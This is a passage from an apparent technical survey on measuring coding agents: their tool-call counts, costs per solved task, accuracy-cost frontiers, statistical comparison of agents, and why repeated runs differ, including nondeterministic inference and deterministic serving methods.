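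A judge that could not see which prompt the agent had received rated 2,801 of the runs for needless checking. Runs with no needless checking made a median of 6 calls. The group with the most made 15 calls and cost 18 times as much, but did not succeed more often. The harness may explain part of the cost difference, because the comparison appears to combine runs in Claude Code with runs in PI.DEV, a lighter harness. Claude Code ran tests in 52% of its calls, compared with 22% for PI.DEV, and cost 5 to 30 times as much per success. It also sent a much longer fixed prompt, which would raise the cost even without extra checks.

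Counts of failed calls can help locate a fault. A few of Weinberger and Hozez's runs, all of which combined Claude Code with a GLM model, got stuck on permissions and had 77 to 79 failed calls each. This happened under different prompts, so the cause was probably the harness. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's file reads failed 37% of the time in OpenHands, while its file views in SWE-agent almost never failed. The model therefore probably had trouble with the interface of the OpenHands tool.

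### Redundant reading and unused tools

Redundant reading is harder to identify than a loop. Kim and colleagues found that agents inspected 8 to 12 times as many files as the reference fix changed, and called this over-exploration. Some of the reading was surely redundant, such as the repeated file views in expensive runs. But the ratio overstates the waste, because careful developers also read code that they don't need to change.

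Counts also show which tools an agent ignores. Xu (2026), in *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?*, gave Claude models access to a language server, a program that can look up where a function is defined and used. When the task was to find the file that needed changing, Opus 4.8 made 50 text searches and never used the language server. When told to use it first, the model still made 51 text searches and only 4 language-server calls, and its success rate fell from 100% to 89%, which suggests it had good reason to ignore the tool.

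When the task was to list every place that calls a function, the same models used the language server for about half of their searches. With the language server alone, Opus reported no false matches, whereas about a quarter of its matches from text search were false. But it found no more true matches than with text search and used 19% more tokens. Tokens per call were almost the same, at 163 and 160. The extra tokens came from additional calls, because the language server returned only locations and the agent had to open the files to check them. A tool that also returned the matching lines might save most of the extra tokens.

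Xu's study is small, with six issues from one project for the first task and five functions for the second. But it shows that how often an agent uses a tool depends on the task, so a team should check several kinds of work before removing a tool that seems unused.

### What the counts miss

Some expensive work adds almost no tool calls. When Weinberger and Hozez asked agents to compare several approaches before choosing one, the agents worked out the alternatives mostly in their reasoning. Runs with one discarded alternative cost 1.9 times as much as runs with none, but the median number of calls rose only from 7 to 8.

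Counts also can't show whether an edit was correct, because a run that ends in a wrong patch can have the same call counts as a successful one. Kim and colleagues found that in 60% to 69% of the more capable models' failures in SWE-agent and OpenHands, the agent had edited the right functions but still produced a wrong patch. In five runs, the agent wrote exactly the reference fix and later overwrote it. When the team submitted those earlier versions, all five passed.

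Making many tool calls is a weak sign that a run will fail. In *TensorBench*, Gemini 3.1 averaged 66 calls on successful runs and 115 on failed ones, but Claude 4.7 averaged 69 on both. A lack of test calls is also an unreliable sign of failure, since only 33 of Claude 4.7's 129 successful runs used pytest, the standard Python test program.

A run can also make more calls and cost less. *AgentLens* (2026) compares two evaluation runs in which total calls rose from 1,302 to 1,548 while the price fell from 21.2 to 9.1. Only the fall in price was too large to be explained by chance. Output tokens increased and output speed doubled, so the second run probably used a cheaper and faster model.

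### Changing the tools and measuring everything

*When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) isolates the effect of tools by changing only the tools an agent can use. It compares three sets: the agent's usual tools, a shell with file editing removed, and a single tool that runs Python or shell scripts. The experiment tested Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.5, with three runs per task. The tasks were 100 repairs from SWE-bench and 93 computing tasks, such as processing a data file.

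Changing the tools affected costs but barely changed success rates. On the repair tasks, replacing Codex's usual tools with the single script tool cut its average number of calls from 22.9 to 17.1 and its cost by 19.9%. The same change raised Claude Code's average from 27.9 to 30.1 calls and its cost by 14.4%, though the cost increase could be due to chance.

Codex's saving probably came more from shorter tool results than from fewer tool calls. The number of model calls stayed almost the same (18.2 and 18.0), so the harness sent the history about as often as before. But the longest 1% of tool results had at least 40,154 characters with the usual tools and at least 16,736 with the script tool, because the scripts selected what to print. The model then had less text to read at every later step. Removing tools didn't save money by itself, as Codex cost 4.8% more with the shell-only set than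 with its usual tools.

With only the script tool, Claude Code's output tokens rose by 40% because it had to write each file change as a Python program. Much of the extra cost came from tasks it failed. On tasks it solved with all three sets of tools, the cost rose by only 4.1%. On the computing tasks, which require less editing of existing code, Claude Code cost 24.6% less with the script tool than with the shell-only set.

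One weakness of the Codex result is that Codex has no setting to switch off its editing tool, so the team could only instruct the model not to use it. The model mostly complied. The logs contain 4 uses of the editing tool in runs with the script tool, compared with 344 in runs with the usual tools.

### Limits on the number of calls

A budget can also limit tool calls directly. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, studied this with agents that answer questions by searching the web. Search services charge by the query, so the total cost is

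C = token cost + Σ cᵢ × Pᵢ

where cᵢ is the number of calls to tool i and Pᵢ is the price of one call. The team set separate limits for searching and for opening pages, then added a tracker that told the agent after each call how much of each budget was left. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the averages per question were:

| Tracker | Limit for each tool | Searches | Pages opened | Cost | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
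| No | 10 | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2¢ | 10.3% |
| No | 30 | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0¢ | 10.5% |
| No | 100 | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9¢ | 12.6% |
| Yes | 10 | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8¢ | 12.8% |

Raising the limit on tool calls from 30 to 100 hardly changed the number of calls, because agents usually stopped long before they reached the limit. With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent did about as well as it had with a limit of 100 and no tracker, at 31% lower cost. With the limit held at 10, adding the tracker increased calls and cost. It seems to have helped the agent use more of the calls it was allowed.

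These results may not carry over to coding agents. Reading a file or running a local test has no price per call, but it adds tokens to the context, which cost money. Weinberger and Hozez estimate that these tokens add 4% to 12% to the cost of a run. Web searches are also fairly uniform, whereas a coding agent limited to ten calls can do more work in each one by writing longer scripts. A limit on tokens or dollars would control the agent's cost more directly.

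## How should cost be weighed against success when agents are compared?

Spending more usually raises an agent's success rate, even if its design is no better. When tests show immediately whether a solution works, anyone can keep requesting solutions from the same model until one passes. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) therefore argued in *AI Agents That Matter* that comparisons of agents should report cost alongside accuracy. One of their examples is AlphaCode, an early system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from almost zero to over 15% with 1,000 tries per problem and to over 30% with a million.

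The team also retested three elaborate coding agents, Reflexion, LDB and LATS, on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. They compared the agents with a much simpler method called warming, which asks a model for a solution. If the solution fails the example tests, the model tries again up to five times, with a little more randomness each time. The best of the three agents was not significantly more accurate than warming, but Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than warming, and LATS cost over 50 times more. A reader who saw only the accuracy scores would have credited planning and debugging with gains that repetition also achieves. HumanEval problems are short and come with example tests, so elaborate designs may still help on harder work such as SWE-bench.

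### Cost per solved task

Cost per attempt is total spending divided by the number of attempts. Cost per solved task is the same total, failures included, divided by the number of successes. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define it for a single problem as

v = C / R

where C is the expected cost of one attempt and R is the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, the first success takes 1/R attempts on average, so an agent that costs $1 an attempt and succeeds half the time costs $2 per solved task. If the agent never succeeds, the cost is infinite.

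Over a whole benchmark, this ratio is an average, not the price of solving any given task. The agent may be unable to solve some tasks, and retrying those only adds to the cost. Retrying also requires a way to tell a success from a failure.

*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports both measures for four agents on 300 tasks:

| Agent | Tasks solved | Cost per attempt | Cost per solved task |
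|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65.67% | 10.2¢ | 15.6¢ |
| B | 72.67% | 36.5¢ | 50.2¢ |
| C | 74.33% | 55.4¢ | 74.5¢ |
| D | 76.67% | 52.0¢ | 67.9¢ |

Agent A has by far the lowest cost per solved task but also the lowest success rate. Switching from A to D adds 41.8 cents per attempt and solves 11 more tasks in every hundred, so each extra solved task costs $3.80, or 24 times A's average cost per solved task. That may still be worth paying, since $3.80 covers less than four minutes of a developer's time at $60 an hour.

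### The accuracy-cost frontier

One agent *dominates* another if it is at least as accurate and no more expensive, and better on at least one of the two. Agent D dominates agent C, so nobody who cares only about cost and accuracy has a reason to choose C. The agents that no other agent dominates, here A, B and D, form the *Pareto frontier*. Among these, a buyer can get more accuracy only by paying more.

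*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends choosing from the frontier instead of ranking agents by score per dollar, because that ratio can favour an agent that is too inaccurate to use. A team that needs at least 70% of its tasks solved can rule out A and then decide whether D is worth 15.5 cents more per attempt than B.

Some researchers draw a stricter frontier that allows for mixtures of agents. If a team sends some tasks to A and the rest to D, its average cost and success rate fall on the straight line between the two. An agent below that line is off the frontier even if no single agent dominates it. B only just stays on the frontier, because sending 64% of tasks to D and the rest to A would solve as many tasks for 36.8 cents an attempt, compared with 36.5 cents for B.

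### Costs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and Stroebl went on to lead the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which applies these ideas on a large scale. Its software accepts any agent wrapped in a small Python function, runs each task in an isolated environment, and records every model call under that task's identifier. It then scores the answers and calculates the cost. Using hundreds of virtual machines at once cuts the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. The leaderboard's 21,730 runs cost an average of $1.84 each.

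The most expensive model was on the frontier for only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, fewer than a third of the models were on it. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which cost 10 cents per million input tokens, appeared most often, on seven benchmarks. This is partly because Kapoor and colleagues allowed mixtures of agents when they drew the frontier and included the option of using no agent, at zero cost and zero accuracy. These choices guarantee a place on the frontier for the agent with the lowest cost per solved task, however few tasks it solves.

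The harness also made a large difference. On a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 in one harness cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 in another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Paying for higher reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. Most of these results come from single runs, though, so small differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

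The frontier in tokens differs from the frontier in dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of the eight benchmarks it attempted, but on the dollar frontier for only one. It used tokens fairly efficiently but cost $15 per million input tokens, 12 times as much as GPT-5. A price cut could therefore have put it on more dollar frontiers without any change in how it worked.

Besides the accounting errors that others later found, the leaderboard's costs for SWE-agent are too high because they leave out cache discounts. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against relying on the running times, because many runs happened at the same time.

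The models in that study are now old, but expensive models are also off the frontier in newer comparisons. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), where agents answer questions about code and write tests, GPT-5.4 dominated Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. *Frontier3DBench* (2026) gave coding agents 145 tasks in creating 3D objects and scenes. Sol, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, scored 66.0 at $1.01 per task. OpenAI's more expensive Astra scored 63.9 at $5.58, and Claude Opus scored 62.3 at $21.17. These costs cover only the final, successful generation attempt at each task, so they understate the cost of agents that needed several tries.

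### Seven more tasks for five times the price

Srinivasan and Menzies used the leaderboard's logs to ask whether a higher-ranked agent is worth its price. They compared 34 runs on the small version of SWE-bench Verified, using the 48 tasks they all shared. The most accurate agent cost $170.78 for the 48 tasks. Another cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer, a gap of 14.6 percentage points. The most accurate agent therefore cost $136.62 more, or about $19.50 for each extra task solved.

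At $60 an hour, that is about 20 minutes of a developer's time. If fixing a failed task by hand takes longer, the expensive agent seems worth the money. But this assumes its lead would hold on new tasks, and with 48 tasks the lead could be luck.

The paper checks this with the exact McNemar test, which looks only at tasks that one agent solved and the other did not. If the two agents are equally good, each such task is like a coin toss. When all *m* of these tasks favour the same agent, the probability of a result at least this one-sided is

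p = 2 × (1/2)^m

The factor of 2 is there because either agent could have been the lucky one. Five tasks give p = 0.063 and six give p = 0.031, so at least six are needed to meet the usual standard of 0.05. On this 48-task benchmark, six tasks is a gap of 12.5 percentage points, the smallest this test can detect.

The observed gap was seven tasks, but the cheaper agent may also have solved some that the leader failed:

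| Solved only by the leader | Solved only by the cheaper agent | p |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.065 |

The gap is seven in every row, but the last row misses the 0.05 threshold. The threshold has to be stricter than that because 34 passes make 561 pairs. Even if all the agents were equally good, a threshold of 0.05 could produce up to about 28 false differences. The correction that Srinivasan and Menzies apply lowers the threshold to about 0.03 for this benchmark. A split of seven to zero would have met it, so the cheaper agent must have solved at least one task that the leader failed. After the correction, the difference between the two agents is *unresolved*, meaning that the test can't rule out equal success rates.

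Across seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks, 27 of the 35 steps from one frontier agent to the next more expensive one were unresolved. On SWE-bench, three of the four steps were unresolved, compared with 40% of all pairs of agents. Neighbours on a frontier often have similar scores, so they are harder to tell apart than agents picked at random.

Larger benchmarks can detect smaller gaps. USACO, with 307 programming-contest problems, was the only benchmark on which every step was resolved. AssistantBench has 33 tasks, so the smallest detectable gap is 18.2 points. Its best and worst agents were only 15.2 points apart, so no pair of agents could have passed the test. The full SWE-bench Verified, with 500 problems, could at best resolve a gap of 1.2 points.

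### Unresolved does not mean equal

A small benchmark leaves many comparisons unresolved whether or not the agents differ, so a buyer needs evidence that any difference is small before treating two agents as equally good. Srinivasan and Menzies found such evidence for very few pairs. On SWE-bench, only 4.8% of pairs had a 90% confidence interval for the difference entirely within 10 points of zero.

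The best estimate is still that the $171 agent's success rate is 14.6 points higher than the $34 agent's. The paper treats the cheaper agent as a candidate for further testing. Running both on 200 of a team's own tasks would cost about $850 at the same cost per attempt, and could at best detect a gap as small as 3 points. That expense is reasonable for a team with thousands of tasks ahead, but not for one with fifty.

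### Choosing an agent without running every test

Running all 34 passes on all 48 tasks cost $5,399.89 at the recomputed prices, which is a strong incentive to test less. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes running new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. Very easy and very hard tasks are of little use for comparing agents, because nearly all agents get the same result on them. This filter cut the number of tasks by 44% to 70% and mostly preserved the ranking. But a subset that preserves a ranking also preserves the parts of it that were due to chance.

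The filter can also distort cost estimates. On SWE-bench, the 20 hardest tasks cost $4.38 per attempt on average, compared with $2.59 for the 27 of medium difficulty. When Srinivasan and Menzies used the true pass rates to select only medium tasks, their estimate of the full benchmark's cost was 20.4% too low. An evaluator wouldn't normally know those pass rates. In a more realistic version, they estimated difficulty from a random first sample and added other tasks when necessary, and the cost estimate was about 3% too low. Using a separate random sample just for costs brought the error below 1%.

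*Successive halving* reduces the cost of comparing agents by dropping weak ones early. In each round, every remaining agent gets the same amount to spend on tasks, and the lower-scoring half then drops out. Srinivasan and Menzies simulated this with the recorded results. They set a limit on what the chosen agent could cost to run, and counted a choice as good if the agent was within the limit and its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best agent within the limit. With successive halving, 80% of choices were good after spending $353.62, or 6.55% of the full cost. Reaching the same rate by testing all the agents on randomly chosen tasks cost $755.98.

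In this simulation, the evaluator could look up the cost of each attempt before paying for it. Successive halving was then the cheapest of five methods on six of the seven benchmarks and tied on the other. In practice, the cost is known only afterwards. Under that condition, successive halving was cheapest on four of the seven and tended to overspend. With a budget of 10% of the full cost on SWE-bench, every simulation went over, though by only $3.04 on average.

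The definition of a good choice is lenient enough to include an agent that trails the leader by 14.6 points, so it helps to look at the accuracy lost as well. With a quarter of the full budget on SWE-bench, the chosen agent scored on average only 1.4 points below the best affordable one, although it was the best only 60.5% of the time. Successive halving therefore seems good for avoiding a bad agent but less reliable for finding the best one.

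### The price of a failure

A frontier can't tell a buyer whether to take a cheap agent that fails often or an expensive one that fails less. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose settling this by putting a price on errors and waiting. The expected cost of a task is then

C + λ_L × L + λ_E × (1 − R)

where C is the cost of running the model, L is the time it takes, and R is the probability of success. The buyer sets λ_L, the price of a second's delay, and λ_E, the price of an error. If time doesn't matter, two agents come out level when the price of an error equals the cost per extra solved task. For the two SWE-bench agents, this is about $19.50.

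If the cheaper agent's failures are plausible patches that each take a reviewer an hour to reject, its seven extra failures cost $420 at $60 an hour, three times what the agent saves. If an automatic test rejects them immediately and the team can leave those tasks undone, the cheaper agent is the better choice, even though the token bill is the same in both cases.

Zellinger and Thomson conclude that buyers should usually take the most powerful model, because errors tend to cost far more than computing. On hard mathematics questions, models that reason before answering were worth their extra cost once an error cost more than one cent. A coding agent's run is much more expensive than a single answer, so by the same reasoning an error would have to cost dollars to justify the stronger model, but many failed patches probably still cost more than that.

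Assigning the same price to every error is a simplification. In the leaderboard's customer-service tasks, some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, which scores zero, the same as doing nothing. Similarly, a patch that passes the tests and later corrupts a database could cost more than a year of model calls, while one that doesn't run is a nuisance.

### Waiting and reliability

Waiting time can also cost more than the tokens. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) measured the effect of having a model review code before submission. When GPT-5.5 reviewed its own code, the pass rate rose by 12.9 percentage points, for an extra 12 cents and 29 seconds per task. That comes to 93 cents and almost four minutes of waiting per extra solved task. For an overnight job, only the 93 cents matter, but if a developer on $60 an hour waits for the result, the delay costs another $3.75. For Claude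 Opus 4.7, self-review added 16 cents and 50 seconds without improving the pass rate, so a team would have to test the extra step with its own model.

Some buyers need an agent that succeeds every time. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, with 20 attempts at each. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at 12.7 cents, and GPT-6 Astra came eighth. The paper also divided each model's total cost by the number of tasks it had solved in all 20 attempts. By that measure, GPT-5.4 was cheapest, at $6.80 per task, and GPT-6 Astra came second, at $7.45. The second ranking is probably more useful to a company that automates refunds, though a developer who checks every patch anyway may prefer the first.

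### How long a cost comparison lasts

In their 2024 paper, Kapoor and colleagues accept that dollar costs are a poor measure for research on training better language models, because prices change and some developers are large enough to run their models more cheaply. But they argue that current prices are what matters to someone choosing a product. They therefore recommend publishing token counts alongside dollar costs, so that readers can recalculate the costs.

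Prices and models change so fast that a comparison can be out of date within weeks. On 9 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that tests models, reported that GPT-6 Astra had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on its Intelligence Index, a general set of tests, at about 40% of Fable's cost per task. Later that month, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) put GPT-6.1 Sol one point behind Astra, at $0.72 per task compared with Astra's $3.26. By 17 November, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol matched Astra's score at about 15% of its cost. A buyer still using Astra would by then have been paying almost seven times as much as necessary for the same score.

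But that score covers much more than programming. On the firm's separate index for coding agents, GPT-6.1 Sol was two points behind GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored three points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol. If the index did not change between the two comparisons, GPT-6.2 Sol was about five points behind Astra. Artificial Analysis traces the drop mainly to questions about existing code, where GPT-6.2 Sol more often left out key facts. A team that wants an agent to explain an unfamiliar project might therefore keep paying for Astra, while one that mostly needs routine fixes could first try the cheaper model on a sample of its own tasks.

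## Why do two runs of the same task differ?

Repeated runs of the same task typically differ in cost by a factor of about two, and some can succeed while others fail. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three open models in two harnesses at two levels of output randomness. Each combination was run ten times on all of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. The best and worst scores from ten identical passes differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent, the model DeepSWE-preview in the harness R2E-Gym, would solve an estimated 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so it would have both successes and failures on more than a third of the problems.

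### Random choice of the next token

Before writing each token, a model computes a score for every token it knows, and the server converts the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score zᵢ and the *temperature* is T, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The server then draws a token at random according to these probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a customer-service agent with four possible next actions, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0:

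| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask a question | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, the agent starts by looking up the order in fewer than two runs out of three. A different first action returns a different tool result, which stays in the context for the rest of the run. At temperature 0, the formula would divide by zero, so servers usually skip random sampling and take the token with the highest score.

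A random draw can still be repeatable, because the random numbers come from an ordinary algorithm that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called the *seed*. Hydari and Iqbal provide a program in which two copies of the small model GPT-2 share a seed and draw the same tokens. But this works only if both copies compute the same probabilities, which may not happen on a busy server.

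### Why temperature zero still gives different texts

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. The chips that run language models keep more digits but round in the same way, and they add up long lists of numbers for every token.

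Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that results differ mainly because of changes in the *batch size*, the number of requests that the server processes together. The batch size affects the order in which numbers are added, and therefore how the results are rounded. When there are many requests, each core of the chip can calculate whole sums by itself, but when there are few, the server splits each sum among several cores to avoid leaving some idle, then adds the partial results. Users can't see how many other requests arrive at the same moment, so to them the rounding seems to change at random. The paper argues that a common explanation, that cores working in parallel finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong. When the lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on one chip, every result was identical to the last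 bit.

These changes are tiny, and they alter the text only when two tokens are almost tied. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran the same prompts alongside different sets of other requests. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 shifted much less. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, recorded a case in which one token's score moved from 24.625 to 24.5, which reversed the order of the top two candidates and changed the rest of the answer. The server was handling only one request at a time, so batch size isn't the only source of numerical differences. The cause was a standard routine that gave varying results on one type of chip.

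Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab repeated the test with routines that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

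Coding agents diverge even earlier. Bjarnason and colleagues found a difference within the first 56 tokens of output in half of their comparisons between DeepSWE-preview runs at temperature 0, and within the first 5 tokens in half of those at temperature 1. The agent had probably not made its first tool call by token 56, which suggests that numerical differences caused the divergence at temperature 0. Temperature 0 did not make scores steadier in any of the six combinations of model and harness, and it lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score in one harness from 31.4% to 20.4%.

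In one pair of runs at temperature 0, the model had to add a method to the web framework Django. Its reasoning was the same for 93 tokens. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file and put the new method in the wrong place. The second searched the whole folder, read more of the code and solved the task.

### Batch-invariant serving and its price

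A calculation routine, or *kernel*, is *batch-invariant* if a request gets exactly the same result whatever other requests share its batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote such kernels for the three operations in a model that involve long sums. The hardest was attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 earlier tokens into four groups of 250 to keep four cores busy, and choose a different number of groups when the load changes. The new kernel fixes the group size. With a size of 256, for example, 1,000 tokens always make three full groups and one of 232.

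Ordinary serving took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts with a small model. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and one with a better attention kernel took 42 seconds, 62% longer than ordinary serving.

SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, has a deterministic mode built on these kernels. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, the mode was 34% slower on average with two of its three attention methods, and about 45% to 55% slower with the third. It accepts a seed for each request, so users can repeat a random draw at temperatures above zero. LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

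The slowdown can also affect customers who don't need determinism. In one test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that required determinism forced the whole batch through the slower kernels and cut the server's output by 56%. The paper's system instead generates text the fast way, checks it and redoes any part that fails the check.

BlockLock, from November 2026, keeps the shape of the computation the same every time without special kernels. It sorts prompts into length classes, pads each prompt to the full width of its class and always processes the same number of prompts together. The additions for a protected request therefore happen in the same order whatever the other prompts contain. In the main tests by Qi and colleagues, BlockLock took 5% to 7% longer than ordinary serving with vLLM, another open-source program. vLLM's own batch-invariant mode took more than twice as long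 as ordinary serving.

An earlier system, *CoRun* (2026), also relies on padding but processes prompts one at a time. Four short requests took about three times as long in Qi and colleagues' version of CoRun as in BlockLock. This comparison favors BlockLock because the CoRun version reserved room for 256 requests but handled only four. With long prompts, the two systems took about the same time.

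BlockLock's guarantee holds only for a fixed batch size on the same hardware and software, and the tests used fairly small models. Padding can also slow runs down, and on one workload BlockLock took 43.5% longer than ordinary batching. Coding agents might be a difficult case because their prompts grow at every step and differ widely in length.

Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) observe in *Detent*, also from November, that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. Results vary because the server switches between kernels as the batch changes, so Detent fixes the values that determine which kernel the server uses. They tested it on larger models spread over several chips, including a 70-billion-parameter model.

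| Method | What stays fixed | Time compared with ordinary serving |
|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels, improved version | Order of addition in every kernel | 1.62 times |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | Order of addition in every kernel | 1.34 times on average |
| BlockLock | Shape of the batch | 1.05 to 1.07 times |
| Detent | Choice of kernel | 1.04 to 1.17 times per output token |

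The models, chips and loads differ between rows, so the table doesn't show which method is fastest. But the slowdown from deterministic serving has clearly shrunk. In the Detent tests, the deterministic modes built into vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as ordinary serving.

An agent's user would notice less of the slowdown than these figures suggest, because tools would still run at normal speed. In the TraceLab logs, model output took 41% of the time per request. If that share held, making the model 34% slower would lengthen a request by about 14%. The server's owner would still lose the full amount of capacity.

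### Closed models: ignored settings and changing versions

All of these methods require control of the server. Someone who uses Claude or GPT through a provider's service can't choose the kernels, see the batch or keep the hardware constant. Some providers accept a seed, but Hydari and Iqbal point out that these providers may promise only best-effort repeatability, because the systems behind the service can change.

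Even the temperature setting may be unavailable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature and two related settings, and some values produce an error. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model accepts requests with a temperature setting but ignores the setting. With no error to alert them, researchers could report an experiment as run at temperature zero when the setting was never applied.

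This makes tests of hosted models hard to interpret. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave economics problems to 38 models through OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to providers. Each model received every version of every problem five times at temperature 0. On average, the answer changed 0.6 to 0.7 times across the five attempts. Rounding may explain some of these changes, but some models may have ignored the temperature setting, and the gateway may have sent repeated requests to different providers.

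Coding agents on closed models also vary from run to run. *EvoWeb* (2026) tests agents on web applications that change over ten successive requests. Over three repetitions of the whole benchmark, the grade had a standard deviation of 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. The grades of the last two models differed by only 0.001, which is too little to rank them. Three repetitions give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation.

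The model behind a name can also change. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI pointed the name `chat-latest` at a new version, so the same request could reach a different model the next day. A more specific name offers better protection, but the output can still change. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) announced on 3 November that text from three existing models, including Opus 4.7, carries a watermark. Text from another of the three, Sonnet 4.6, might not carry it when generated with a non-default temperature. This suggests that the watermark affects how the server picks tokens. If so, the same prompt could give different text before and after the change.

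Unannounced changes are harder to establish. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported in April that users had complained for weeks that Opus 4.6 had got worse. Anthropic denied making changes to free up computing power for other projects, but that denial doesn't rule out changes for other reasons. Complaints alone can't show whether the model changed, since ordinary variation also produces bad weeks. Running a fixed set of tasks many times before the suspected change and again afterwards would give better evidence.

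A conversation can also switch models partway through. If a retry or a refusal moves it from Fable 5.2 to a model that can't read Fable's stored reasoning, Anthropic's service removes that reasoning and the request succeeds. The new model then continues with only the visible text and tool calls.

### Tools that return different results

A perfectly repeatable model would still produce different runs if its tools returned different results. For example, a web page may have changed since the last run, or a command may install a newer version of a package. A test that compares dates may fail only near midnight. Programmers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. An agent that sees such a failure may take twenty steps trying to fix code that already works.

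Two runs can also differ because of small, easily overlooked changes in tool output. The Python test program pytest ends its report with the time the tests took, such as "3 passed in 0.42s". In the next run the time may be 0.45s, which gives the model a different context from then on, even though nothing important has changed. Temporary folder names, process numbers and file dates have the same effect. Setting a random seed doesn't help, because it fixes the random draw but not the input. Researchers can remove much of this variation by running the agent in a container with fixed package versions, no network access and an artificial clock.

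### Retries, timeouts and parallel work

The harness adds variation that depends on timing. If a call to the provider fails, the harness usually repeats it, and the second response may propose a different action from the lost one. If a test suite takes about 60 seconds and the harness stops commands after 60, the agent will see the results in some runs and a timeout in others.

When several tool calls or subagents work in parallel, a harness may add their results to the context in the order they finish, so a small delay changes the text the model receives next. If two subagents edit the same file, the order can also determine which version is kept. The harness can keep the order of results consistent by waiting for all of them and adding them in the order of the calls, though this adds some delay. Giving each subagent its own copy of the files prevents them from overwriting each other's edits,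 but someone has to merge the copies afterwards.

Compacting the history adds variation to long runs, because two summaries of the same history can keep different details. Bjarnason and colleagues used harnesses that never shorten the history, so their results don't include this effect.

### How small differences add up

Suppose that at each step an agent has a 2% chance of taking a different action from the one it took in an earlier run. The chance that a new run of *n* steps follows the same path throughout is

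(1 − 0.02)^n

If each step has a 2% chance of producing a different action, the chance that two runs still match is 82% after 10 steps, 45% after 40 and 20% after 80. In a step with 400 output tokens, a 2% chance requires only about one action-changing token in 20,000.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, but real steps often aren't. For example, differences might arise only when the server is busy. If half of all runs fall in busy periods and the chance of a difference in those runs is 4% per step, the average is still 2%, but about 60% of 40-step runs follow the earlier path instead of 45%.

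The 2% is an illustration, and measurements of the real rate are scarce. Qi and colleagues describe a test with 188 requests that each required a function call, which is similar to a tool call. For two of the requests, about 1%, the call changed when the batch changed. Rounding alone may therefore change fewer than 2% of steps, at least for short requests to small models. Random sampling and changes in the tools would raise the rate.

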